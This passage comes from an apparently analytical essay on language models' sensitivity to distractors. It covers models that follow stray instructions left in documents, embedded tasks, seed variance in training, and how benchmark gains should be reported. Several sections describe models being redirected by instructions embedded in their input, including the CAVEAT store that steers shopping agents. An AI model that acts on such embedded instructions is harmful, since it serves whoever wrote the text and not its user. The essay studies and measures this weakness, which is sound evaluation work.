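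Without reasoning, Qwen3 models did worse as they got larger (inverse scaling), with the average pass rate falling from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. Turning reasoning on made the ordinary Qwen3 models worse but helped three mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, both from 2025, generally did better than the open models but still followed some stray remarks.

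Su and colleagues attribute the trend to helpfulness. A larger model is better at inferring what a writer wants, so it may recognize a leftover comment as a request and try to carry it out. A smaller model may process the comment as more text. If training rarely includes instructions the model should ignore, a model that follows every instruction would earn the same reward as one that follows only the user's, much as two rules for using numbers can fit the same school problems.

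To support this explanation, they measured the probability each model assigned to good answers and to bad ones that followed the stray remarks. The bad answers were 2.24 times as surprising as the good ones for the smallest model, but only 1.30 times as surprising for the 32-billion-parameter model. However, all the bad answers came from Qwen3-235B. Larger Qwen3 models probably write more like it, so its answers might be less surprising to them regardless of content.

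The measurement also does not isolate the effect of helpfulness, because the models differ in size and Su and colleagues did not vary how much each was trained to be helpful. Some stray remarks are also ambiguous. A person asked to edit a draft marked "shorten this paragraph" might reasonably shorten the paragraph. Larger models could lose points for responding to such a remark even when following it makes sense.

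Su and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 2,000 examples. The reward was the share of checklist items that the answer satisfied, so following one stray remark and getting everything else right earned 0.8 instead of 1. These are the pass rates before and after training:

| Where the user's request appeared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| In the same message as the document | 54.0% | 66.0% |
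| In a later message | 63.4% | 66.3% |
| In the developer's standing instructions | 60.0% | 75.5% |

The largest gain was 15.5 percentage points, or 26% in relative terms, although the paper reports it as 15.5%. All the training examples put the request in the same message, so the improvement carried over to other arrangements. Scores on two general tests of instruction following rose by less than one point each, which suggests that the model learned to ignore stray remarks without becoming less willing to follow real requests. However, the same process generated the training and test examples, and the paper did not compare this reward, which gives credit for each item, with an all-or-nothing reward or supervised fine-tuning. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can help, but not that it works better than those methods.

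### Using a stray fact and following a stray instruction

Using Janet's bulk discount is a mistake about which facts matter, and better reasoning should help with it. Better reasoning may not stop a model from turning a translation into JSON because of a leftover remark. That mistake is about whose request to follow, and a model can understand the remark and still treat it as a request.

The Qwen3 family gives some evidence that these weaknesses are separate. Lee and colleagues tested six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, on NoisyBench. Larger models generally lost less accuracy to distractors, although the two largest barely differed. On DistractionIF, however, larger Qwen3 models did worse. Zhang and colleagues also found that Qwen3-4B resisted all five kinds of embedded task better than Qwen3-8B on knowledge questions. The tests differ in other ways, but opposite trends within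 one family would be hard to explain if distractibility were a single trait.

The OLMo 2 result is evidence that reinforcement learning with checkable answers can make a model more likely to follow stray instructions, but we can infer little from it about whether the same training makes a model more likely to use an irrelevant number or document.

### Could undisclosed rewards explain the differences?

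The developers of leading models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 do not disclose their full reward designs. They may reward correct answers, good use of sources, helpfulness or, through a length penalty, short reasoning, in proportions that vary by task. Outsiders can only ask whether such differences could be large enough to explain why the models differ so much in their sensitivity to irrelevant information.

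Reinforcement learning on noisy prompts can have large effects. On MultihopRAG with hard negatives, training with an outcome reward raised DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score from 26% to 47%, a gain about half the size of the 41-point gap between Gemini-2.5-Flash and gpt-oss-120b on the same test. But the same training barely changed Qwen3-4B's score, which went from 29% to 28%, and adding RARE, a reward for using evidence, did not raise the DeepSeek score further. Including distractors in reinforcement learning prompts may therefore matter more than adding a reward for using evidence. If so, part of the effect attributed to reward design would come from training data.

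Models can differ even more on embedded tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, both from early 2025, scored 98.0% and 96.1% on the clean mathematics problems used by Zhang and colleagues. With an arithmetic task embedded in the prompt, Claude scored 74.4% and DeepSeek 2.2%. Yu and colleagues describe DeepSeek-R1's reward as based only on rules and outcomes, which is consistent with such a reward leaving this weakness in place. But Anthropic may have trained Claude specifically to keep to its original instructions, so the gap does not show that an outcome reward caused DeepSeek's failure.

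The uneven results on NoisyBench are harder to explain by one general reward. On MultihopRAG, for example, an unrelated document hurt DeepSeek-R1-0528's performance far more than a hard negative did. If a reward had made the model rely on whatever appeared in its prompt, the hard negative should have been at least as harmful. Different rewards or prompts for different kinds of task could produce this pattern, but no public information shows that they did. Reward design therefore more plausibly explains why models differ in following stray instructions than why they differ in using stray facts.

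## Chance: whether the same training recipe can give different results

Two developers could use the same data, length policy and rewards and still produce different models, because training involves chance. It starts from random parameters and takes the examples in a random order. In reinforcement learning, the model also samples its answers at random. A number called the seed fixes these random choices, so researchers can repeat a training run and change only the seed.

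Changing either the starting parameters or the order of the data is enough to make two training runs differ. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much prediction error varied across repeated training runs of small models. Changing only one of these factors produced roughly 90% as much variation as changing both.

### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it can produce many models that score equally well on ordinary test data but behave differently elsewhere.

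One of their examples is an epidemic forecast. Early in an outbreak, infections grow at a rate of β - 1/D, where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. If β is 0.3 and D is 10, the growth rate is 0.2 a day. If β is 0.7 and D is 2, it is also 0.2. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well, so which pair the fitting procedure arrives at depends on where it starts. But in the standard epidemic model, the first pair predicts that about 30% of the population will be infected at the peak, and the second predicts about 5%.

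The same thing can happen in language models, which have far more parameters. Training changes the parameters step by step to reduce errors, so nothing pushes it to switch between solutions that make equally few errors. For example, if the training data fit both "use all the numbers" and "use only the numbers needed", the starting parameters and the order of the examples can determine which rule the model learns.

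D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from a bias in the data. If the data favored a shortcut, identically trained models would all tend to learn it and share the same fault, whereas their faults should vary from run to run if the data leave the choice open. A developer can therefore repeat the training to help identify which problem they have.

### One hundred copies of BERT

The best-known demonstration uses BERT, a 2018 Google model that classifies text rather than writing it. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

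All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues then tested whether the copies relied on the shortcut of assuming that one sentence implies another whenever it contains all the other's words. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%, where guessing would give 50%. On the wider category of pairs for which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%.

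*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a later finding that, among these copies, those that used grammar lay in a different "basin" from those that used the shortcut. Basins are regions of low error separated by regions of higher error. Once training enters one, it is unlikely to leave.

### Repeated runs with distractors

Another study of older models, *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (2020), tested distractors, which McCoy's sentences do not contain. Zhou, Nie and colleagues trained each of eight models on the same sentence task with ten seeds. Three of their tests come from *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference* (2018) and add a phrase that is always true. Two add it to the end of the second sentence in each pair, one using "and true is true" and the other "and false is not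 true". The third adds "and true is true" five times to the first sentence.

The table shows average accuracy in percent for the three largest models, with the standard deviation across seeds.

| Model | Clean | "True is true" | "False is not true" | "True is true" five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 86.8 ± 0.2 | 64.5 ± 1.7 | 62.3 ± 1.6 | 84.2 ± 0.2 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.0 ± 0.2 | 63.1 ± 1.7 | 60.0 ± 2.0 | 87.7 ± 0.2 |
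| XLNet-large | 89.3 ± 0.2 | 67.5 ± 2.4 | 60.5 ± 3.3 | 87.3 ± 0.2 |

In these results, chance mattered most where the distractor was most harmful. A phrase at the end of the second sentence made the runs differ about ten times as much as on the clean test. Five phrases in the first sentence did little harm, and the runs agreed closely.

RoBERTa and XLNet had almost the same average accuracy when the input included the phrase "and false is not true". But if someone trained each model only once, the two scores would differ by more than four points about 30% of the time, assuming normally distributed scores. That person might then look in the models' design or data for the cause of a difference that came from chance.

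Zhou and colleagues also tested two smaller models on questions about a passage, after adding a sentence that resembled the question but contained a wrong answer. The added sentence lowered XLNet-base's score from 89.3 to 69.2 and raised the standard deviation across seeds from 0.4 to 1.2.

To explain the larger spread, they split the variance of a model's accuracy into two parts. For a test of N questions, let C_i be 1 if the model answers question i correctly and 0 if it does not:

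variance of accuracy = (1/N²) × [sum of the variances of C_i + 2 × sum of the covariances of C_i and C_j]

The second sum runs over all pairs of questions and is large when answers change together. For BERT-base with "and true is true", the standard deviation was 0.90 points, but it would have been only 0.19 if each answer had changed independently. A new seed seems to change how the model handles the phrase in general, which changes many answers at once. An error bar calculated as if the questions were independent will therefore understate how much a retrained model might differ.

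D'Amour and colleagues extended this work to pretraining. They pretrained BERT-large five times, then fine-tuned each version 20 times. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. When "and false is not true" was added to the test, their statistics imply that the pretraining and fine-tuning seeds each caused roughly half of the variance in scores.

A model's rank on the standard test was almost unrelated to its rank when "and true is true" was added (correlation 0.08). A developer who trained several models and kept the one with the best standard score would therefore not be selecting for resistance to distractors.

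### Evidence from newer models

No published study seems to have measured sensitivity to distractors across repeated training runs of a reasoning model. The closest evidence from 2026 concerns rewording. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B twice with GRPO, changing only the seed. They tested it with questions about the order described by scrambled statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob". The two runs scored 87.6% and 87.9% across twelve kinds of relation kept out of training.

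Jiang and Zhai then rewrote the statements without changing their meaning, for example as "Bob is behind Amy". On front-and-behind problems, one run gave the same answer to both wordings 73.3% of the time and the other 67.3%. The runs' accuracy on the original wording of these problems also differed by three points, so consistency was not the only difference between them. Jiang and Zhai also tested irrelevant statements, but report those results only for models they had not trained.

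They also tested a reward bonus for giving consistent answers. It raised consistency by 1.8 points with one random seed and 0.2 with the other. Changing only the seed shifted consistency by 1.3 to 2.8 points. The gains from RARE, Lee and colleagues' reward for using evidence, were of similar size and came from only three starting models, so some of those gains could be due to chance in training.

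Ordinary benchmark scores can also vary between training runs. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), three reinforcement learning runs of Qwen3.5-9B averaged between 84.2% and 84.8% over 14 benchmarks. But in *Projected Distillation* (2026), three runs of a different training method scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on competition mathematics. Retesting one finished model typically changed its score by only about 0.6 points. A developer would notice the 31.1% and discard that run, but a run that was weak only against distractors would pass the same check.

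### Whether chance matters less in larger models

In pretraining, some abilities appear under some random seeds and not others. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) released *PolyPythias*, a set of models in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. Accuracy was mostly stable, apart from two unstable runs at the largest size. But models of the same size agreed only moderately on individual answers, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, so models with similar accuracy often made different mistakes.

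Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, gave these models a repeated sequence of numbers to continue. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million learned to continue it, but some of the smaller models never did. The ability appeared suddenly, when certain attention heads began to copy from the right place. Inserting those attention patterns into a slightly earlier version of the same model recovered most of the ability. Irrelevant text also affects models through attention, so chance in how heads develop could plausibly affect a model's sensitivity to it, though Baherwani and colleagues did not test this.

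Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of size in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They reset the last layers of Qwen2.5 models with 80 different seeds and trained them again on news and multiple-choice questions. Some of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored near zero because they had not learned the answer format, while the rest scored 25% or more. With the same data, all the 1.5-billion-parameter models scored around 25% or better. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) also found an effect of size in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*. Larger models' predictions grew more alike across seeds late in training, but the smallest models' predictions never did.

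However, larger models are not always less affected by chance. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. Excluding noise from the choice of test questions, the estimated standard deviation across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger.

In Zhao's experiments, runs split into two groups when the model was just large enough, or had just enough data, to learn the skill. Frontier models may therefore vary little between training runs in school arithmetic, which they have mastered, and vary more in skills they have only partly learned, such as ignoring a misleading report. Outsiders cannot check this because developers release only one finished version of each model.

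### Why one model per recipe is not enough

D'Amour and colleagues conclude that a stress test result describes one trained model, not its architecture or training method. The same applies to the results for the 38 models in Akimitsu's experiment. Even if every developer published its full recipe, comparing one model per recipe could not show whether a difference came from the recipe or the random seed.

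Chance alone probably doesn't explain the largest gaps in NoisyBench. The standard deviations in Zhou's distractor tests were mostly one to three points, while Gemini-2.5-Flash and gpt-oss-120b differed by 41 points on MultihopRAG with hard negatives. But McCoy's results show that a different seed can change accuracy by more than 60 points on a narrow test.

Gemini-2.5-Pro and Gemini-2.5-Flash have similar patterns of losses, which is further evidence against chance, because weaknesses acquired at random would be unlikely to match. But developers sometimes train a smaller model on a larger one's answers, which could pass on a weakness that began by chance.

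### How to separate chance from the recipe

To measure how much chance matters, researchers would train several models with each recipe and compare the variance within recipes with the variance between them. The recipes should differ in only one respect, such as whether the training data contain distractors. In the invented example in the table, every model has 90% accuracy without distractors, and the table shows how many percentage points accuracy drops when distractors are added.

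| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Seed 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small effect of chance, recipe A | 8 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 10 |
| Small effect of chance, recipe B | 18 | 21 | 19 | 22 | 20 |
| Large effect of chance, recipe A | 2 | 18 | 4 | 16 | 10 |
| Large effect of chance, recipe B | 12 | 28 | 14 | 26 | 20 |

In both cases, recipe A has a mean drop of 10 points and recipe B has a mean drop of 20. The variance of those two means is 50. Some of that variance comes from chance, because each mean averages only four runs, so we subtract a quarter of the variance within recipes.

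In the first case, the average variance within recipes is 4, which leaves 50 - 1 = 49 between them. The recipe accounts for 49/53, or 92%, of the total variance. In the second case, the variance within recipes is 66.7, which leaves 50 - 16.7 = 33.3 between them. The recipe accounts for a third of the total, and chance accounts for the rest. If researchers trained one model with each recipe in the second case, a quarter of the possible pairings would lead them to conclude that B was more resistant.

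We can apply the same calculation to Zhou's three large models by treating each as a recipe. Chance accounts for about 1% of the variance in clean accuracy, but about a third of the variance in the accuracy drop when "and true is true" is added, and about two fifths when "and false is not true" is added. Three models are too few to estimate these shares precisely, but clean accuracy was clearly a poor guide to how much chance affected the drop.

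Three seeds per recipe may not be enough. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that a common exact test cannot give a p-value below 0.10 with three runs per method, even if every run of one method beats every run of the other. With four runs per method, the minimum is 0.03. Each model also needs to be tested several times, so that noise in its answers isn't mistaken for an effect of the training seed.

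Researchers already run small experiments of this kind. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) compares three reward designs with three seeds each. The design that rewarded only exact matches did worst with every seed. If the designs were equally good, some design would still come last with all three seeds one time in nine, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

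Repeating a frontier model's entire pretraining several times would be extremely expensive. Repeating only the reinforcement learning would cost much less, but all the runs would share whatever the model had acquired by chance in pretraining. In the BERT experiments, chance differences from pretraining accounted for about half of the variance on one distractor test.

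## What the differences mean for reported capability gains

Developers usually report a new model's gain in clean accuracy, which is its accuracy on inputs without distractors. People who use the model on search results or long email threads also need to know how much of that gain remains when the input contains distractors, because similar models can differ greatly in how much accuracy they lose.

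### The gain identity

Accuracy with a distractor is clean accuracy minus the accuracy drop. Subtracting the older model's result from the newer model's gives:

gain with distractors = clean gain + older model's drop - newer model's drop

Suppose accuracy without distractors rises from 80% in an older model to 88% in a newer one, and distractors lower the older model's accuracy by 10 percentage points and the newer model's by 15. The gain with distractors is then 8 + 10 - 15 = 3 percentage points. If both models had lost 15 points, the gain would still have been 8 points.

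Distractors reduce a new model's gain over an older one only if the new model's score drops more than the older model's. A large drop in the new model's score does not by itself show that its progress is an illusion, because the older model may have lost just as much. Measuring the difference between the two drops requires giving both models the same tasks and the same distractors.

### A gain that survives

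In Akimitsu's economics experiment, models that reason by default did much better than models with no reasoning mode:

| Models | Clean | With irrelevant passage | Accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning mode (5 models) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 points |
| Reason by default (17 models) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 points |
| Gain | 22.2 points | 24.7 points | |

The identity gives 22.2 + 13.9 - 11.4 = 24.7, so the gain was slightly larger with the passage than without it. The extra 2.5 points could easily be noise, because the difference between the two drops has a six-point margin of error. But even at the unfavorable end of that margin, the gain with the passage would be about 19 points, compared with 22 without it. The two groups contain different models, so the gain reflects other improvements as well as reasoning.

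Across all 38 models, clean accuracy was unrelated to the drop, so a clean gain on these problems carries over in full on average. It may not for a particular pair of models. Replacing the most resistant of the strongest models with the most sensitive would require a clean gain of 21 points to keep accuracy with the passage from falling. High accuracy and a small drop can go together, though. Qwen3.7 Max had the highest overall accuracy, at 79%, and one of the smallest drops. Claude Sonnet 4, the only model the passage did not hurt, had only average accuracy.

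### A gain that mostly disappears

Moving from Gemini-2.5-Flash to Gemini-2.5-Pro gives a different result on NoisyBench. Lee and colleagues report harmonic means, so the last row shows the gain recalculated with arithmetic means.

| | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
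| Gain | 7.2 | 5.6 | 5.6 | 2.4 |
| Gain, ordinary means | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.5 | 2.8 |

With hard negatives, Flash lost 25.0 points and Pro lost 29.8, which cut Pro's advantage by about two thirds, from 7.2 points to 2.4. Ordinary means give nearly the same result. With random documents, the harmonic mean suggests that more than a fifth of the advantage disappears, but the ordinary mean shows no loss.

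The average also hides large differences between tasks. On the AIME25 competition problems, Pro's lead over Flash was 14.4 points on clean input and 13.2 with hard negatives. On the BBEH-Mini puzzles, it shrank from 19.0 points to 4.4. On MuSiQue, Pro led by 5.3 points on clean input but trailed by 8.1 with hard negatives. Pro and Flash are the larger and smaller models of the same 2025 generation, so these figures show the benefit of paying for the larger model, not improvement over time.

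### The same model before and after further training

The identity also applies to two versions of one model. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put strings of made-up words before ordinary exam questions. Among other models, they tested two open ones before and after post-training, the stages that follow pretraining:

| Model | Clean, before | Clean, after | With made-up words, before | With made-up words, after |
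|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 72.5 | 73.8 | 71.5 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 58.5 | 78.5 | 58.0 | 78.4 |

Post-training raised Qwen's clean score by 1.3 points but lowered its score with the irrelevant text by 2.2. Gemma gained about 20 points with or without the irrelevant text. The drop in score caused by irrelevant text often differs by a few points between models, so a clean gain of one or two points can easily disappear or reverse when the text is added, while a gain of 20 points is much more likely to hold.

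### Three claims that need different evidence

People who cite distractor results often conflate three claims: that benchmark scores overstate how well models handle messy input, that distractors change which model is best, and that the ability a benchmark measures is not real.

The evidence that reported capability gains are overstated comes from how much accuracy drops when irrelevant text is added. That evidence is strong when the added text looks relevant, as in Akimitsu's experiment, where 37 of 38 models did worse, but weak when the text is clearly unrelated to the problem. When Zhang, Koyejo and Yang added 10,000 tokens of made-up words, GPT-5.5's average accuracy changed by no more than 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks.

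Benchmark scores can be too high even when the rankings are right. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, reworded the questions in six benchmarks and retested 34 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024. Scores fell significantly, but the models stayed in roughly the same order. These results are historical and concern rewording rather than distractors, but they show why a drop shared by every model is little help in choosing between them.

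Rankings change only when some models lose more than others. On NoisyBench, gpt-oss-120b ranked third of seven on clean input and first with hard negatives. The four larger models stayed ahead of the three smaller ones in every condition, so distractors reordered only models of similar ability. In *QMFOL* (2026), a test of logical reasoning, Qwen3.5-27B reasoned better than the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 but was less robust when the test added 20 irrelevant rules.

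The largest reversal among recent models needs more caution, because most of the alterations behind it were not distractors. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as agents on 25 professional tasks in banking, consulting and law, and on 25 tasks that require software tools. Each task also had twelve altered versions, of which four added irrelevant information and eight removed information or made it false. On the professional tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the clean versions (88.0 to 84.0) but much lower on the altered ones (47.0 to 80.3).

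Flash's 41-point drop across 300 altered tasks is equivalent to losing full credit on 123 of them. Yet when Xu and colleagues reviewed every case in which Flash passed the clean version and failed the altered one, they found only ten among the professional tasks. Partial credit in the scoring may account for the rest, but the two figures are hard to reconcile. In the same test, GLM-5.2 scored 16 points higher than GLM-5.1 on the clean professional tasks and 19 points higher on the altered versions, so the improvement was still present after the tasks were altered. Both gains are uncertain because there were only 25 tasks.

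The strongest claim is that the ability is not real, and an accuracy drop cannot establish it. A solver who can work out an answer may still follow a misleading detail, as the adults who added up the store's prices did. This weakens Akimitsu's argument that adding an irrelevant passage separates recalling a familiar pattern from working out an answer. To show that the ability is missing, researchers would need evidence that the model's correct answers on problems without distractors came from something else, such as memorization. The wording of the distractors also matters, as the dispute over no-op clauses and pattern matching showed.

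Some of the best evidence that the ability is real comes from mathematics. In 2026, AI systems proved new theorems, and proof-checking software verified every step of some of the proofs. A proof's validity does not depend on how the system found it, and no system could have memorized a proof that did not yet exist. But these successes provide almost no evidence about how models handle distractors. A precisely stated theorem contains little irrelevant text. A system with a proof checker can also make many attempts and discard the failures, while a model that summarizes a contract usually has no such checker.

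### How brittle are current models?

The results with made-up words support the view that models remain brittle, even though average accuracy barely moved. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang asked each question 20 times with the irrelevant text and 20 times without it, then measured how much accuracy changed on each question, subtracting an estimate of the change due to chance. GPT-5.5's average accuracy on GPQA's graduate science questions rose by 0.6 points, but its accuracy on individual questions changed by an average of 4.9 points and fell by 12.2 points on the worst-affected tenth. The corresponding fall for Mistral Large 3 was 53.2 points. The argument that models are interpreting an ambiguous clause does not apply to made-up words, because nobody could reasonably read a string of them as a hint.

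These changes mostly cancel out in an average, so a benchmark gain can be real while individual answers become less reliable. Post-training raised Gemma's score by 20 points whether or not the prompt included the made-up words. But on the 10% of questions where those words lowered the score most, the loss grew from 24.5 points before post-training to 40.7 after.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) also found that accuracy rose considerably across 15 models released from early 2024 to mid-2026, while overall reliability improved only a little. They measured reliability by testing whether each model gave consistent results, coped with rewording and technical faults, and could predict its own failures. They did not test distractors, though, and most models already handled the technical faults well.

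The argument against treating models as brittle is that they become robust as they master a task. In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models questions from six datasets, each in 24 versions with changes such as rewording and added random characters. They counted a model as robust on a question only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions. Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On easy movie reviews, models judged the writer's opinion correctly 95% to 97% of the time and were robust on 81% to 94% of the questions.

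Part of this link is unavoidable, because a model that is nearly always right will usually give the same answer. The result fits school mathematics, where current models have near-perfect scores and very small drops, but it fits harder tasks less well. In Akimitsu's experiment, better models did not lose fewer points, and even Ashury-Tahan's data contain a clear exception. On a set of yes-or-no questions, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one point in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

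Newer models and more reasoning both seem to reduce the harm from meaningless text. On MMLU-Pro, a broad set of exam questions, the worst-affected tenth fell by 26.2 points for GPT-5.4 and 10.0 for GPT-5.5, both without reasoning. Even a low level of reasoning closed most of that gap. High effort largely removed GPT-5.4's calculation errors, but it still sometimes solved the wrong problem or applied the wrong rule. Current models are therefore robust to many kinds of irrelevant text on tasks they have mastered. The evidence for brittleness is strongest on difficult tasks with irrelevant text that looks relevant.

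### Wrong answers that look right

A drop in accuracy would matter less if users could tell which answers were wrong. To see whether they could, Akimitsu had a grader examine the explanations as well as the answers. An explanation counted as coherent if the final answer followed from the reasoning shown. These are the results when the prompt requested an explanation:

| Share of responses | Clean | With irrelevant passage |
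|---|---|---|
| Final answer correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| Reasoning matches the reference solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
| Explanation given | 93.2% | 92.4% |
| Answer follows from the reasoning | 85.9% | 84.6% |

The passage made correct answers and correct reasoning much less common, but it had no statistically significant effect on whether the model gave an explanation or whether the explanation was coherent.

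The coherence figures include correct answers, so they give only a minimum for how many wrong answers were coherent. With the passage, 50.9% of responses were wrong and 15.4% were incoherent. Even if every incoherent response was also wrong, 35.5% of responses would still be wrong but coherent, which is about 70% of the wrong answers.

A reviewer who accepts every answer that follows from its explanation would accept about the same number in both conditions, but at least 28% of the accepted answers would be wrong on clean problems and at least 42% on problems with the irrelevant passage. This check was already a poor test of correctness, and the passage makes it worse without giving the reviewer any sign of a problem. Cost and response time would not reveal the problem either, since responses to problems with the passage were no more expensive and arrived about 12% sooner.

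Users cannot detect the drop in accuracy from the models' own difficulty ratings. The models answered the versions with the passage correctly less often than the clean ones, but rated them an average of 0.18 points easier on the scale from 1 to 10. This difference is small and not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), so it is weak evidence that distractors make models more confident. But the 95% interval runs from about 0.38 points easier to 0.02 points harder, which rules out an increase in rated difficulty large enough to alert a user.

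Agents can also fail to notice a problem. Xu and colleagues read the full records of 30 tasks that DeepSeek-V4-Flash completed in the clean version and failed in the altered one. In 27 of them, the agent never remarked that a value or conclusion might be wrong. The alterations included false and missing information, so this result does not reflect distractors alone.

Users therefore need to check the answer against something else, such as a known result, a separate calculation or a second attempt with the doubtful passage removed. Asking another company's model may catch some errors, because in tests with made-up words, the questions on which one model got worse were almost unrelated to those on which another did. But a passage that looks relevant could still mislead several models in the same way.

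### What a score report should include

To use the gain identity, readers need paired results for both the older and the newer model. The report should also say how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) proposes similar reporting for reworded questions, with three figures: the share of questions a model answers correctly in every wording, its average accuracy across wordings, and the share it answers correctly in at least one.

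People who did not write the distractors should check that the distractors are irrelevant and check the clean tasks for errors. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in a customer service test because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy was significantly higher on the corrected set.

A report should give an interval for the gain itself. *Benchmark Factory* (2026) does this for a set of agent tasks without distractors. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a gain of 5.3 points with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 8.9. To test whether distractors shrink a gain, researchers must compare four scores, one for each model with and without distractors, and the result is less certain than a comparison of two. If the four scores were independent and each had a standard error of two points, the change in the gain would have a standard error of four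 points. A test large enough to show a five-point gain may be far too small to show that distractors cut it in half.

The reasoning effort can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Benchmark Factory*, raising Claude Opus 4.7 from low to high effort added 6.2 points, slightly more than the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The effect is much larger in *CAVEAT* (2026), which tests shopping agents in an online store that tries to steer them away from the best purchase. The table shows how often they made that purchase anyway:

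| Model | Low effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 11.7% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 51.7% | 90.0% |

At equal effort, GPT-5.6-Sol leads GPT-5.5 by about 40 points. But comparing GPT-5.5 at medium effort, where it scored 50.0%, with GPT-5.6-Sol at low effort would make the gain look like less than two points. The same problem can arise in any comparison that leaves out the effort settings, although these scores involve deliberate steering rather than ordinary distractors.

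The test problems should stay private, while the design and results are public. Outside researchers can still check the problems on request if they agree not to publish them or train on them, as in Akimitsu's experiment.

Some evaluators already publish parts of this. Rabanser's group at Princeton has a public dashboard with repeated runs, error bars and tests of rewording and technical faults, but no paired distractor results. Epoch AI, a research organization, publishes 90% intervals with its index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks but does not report accuracy drops. Akimitsu comes closest, with paired results, intervals, default reasoning settings and private problems, but has not published an independent audit of the irrelevant passages. None of these sources covers what developers report in their own system cards, so it is unclear whether any laboratory publishes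 the full set.
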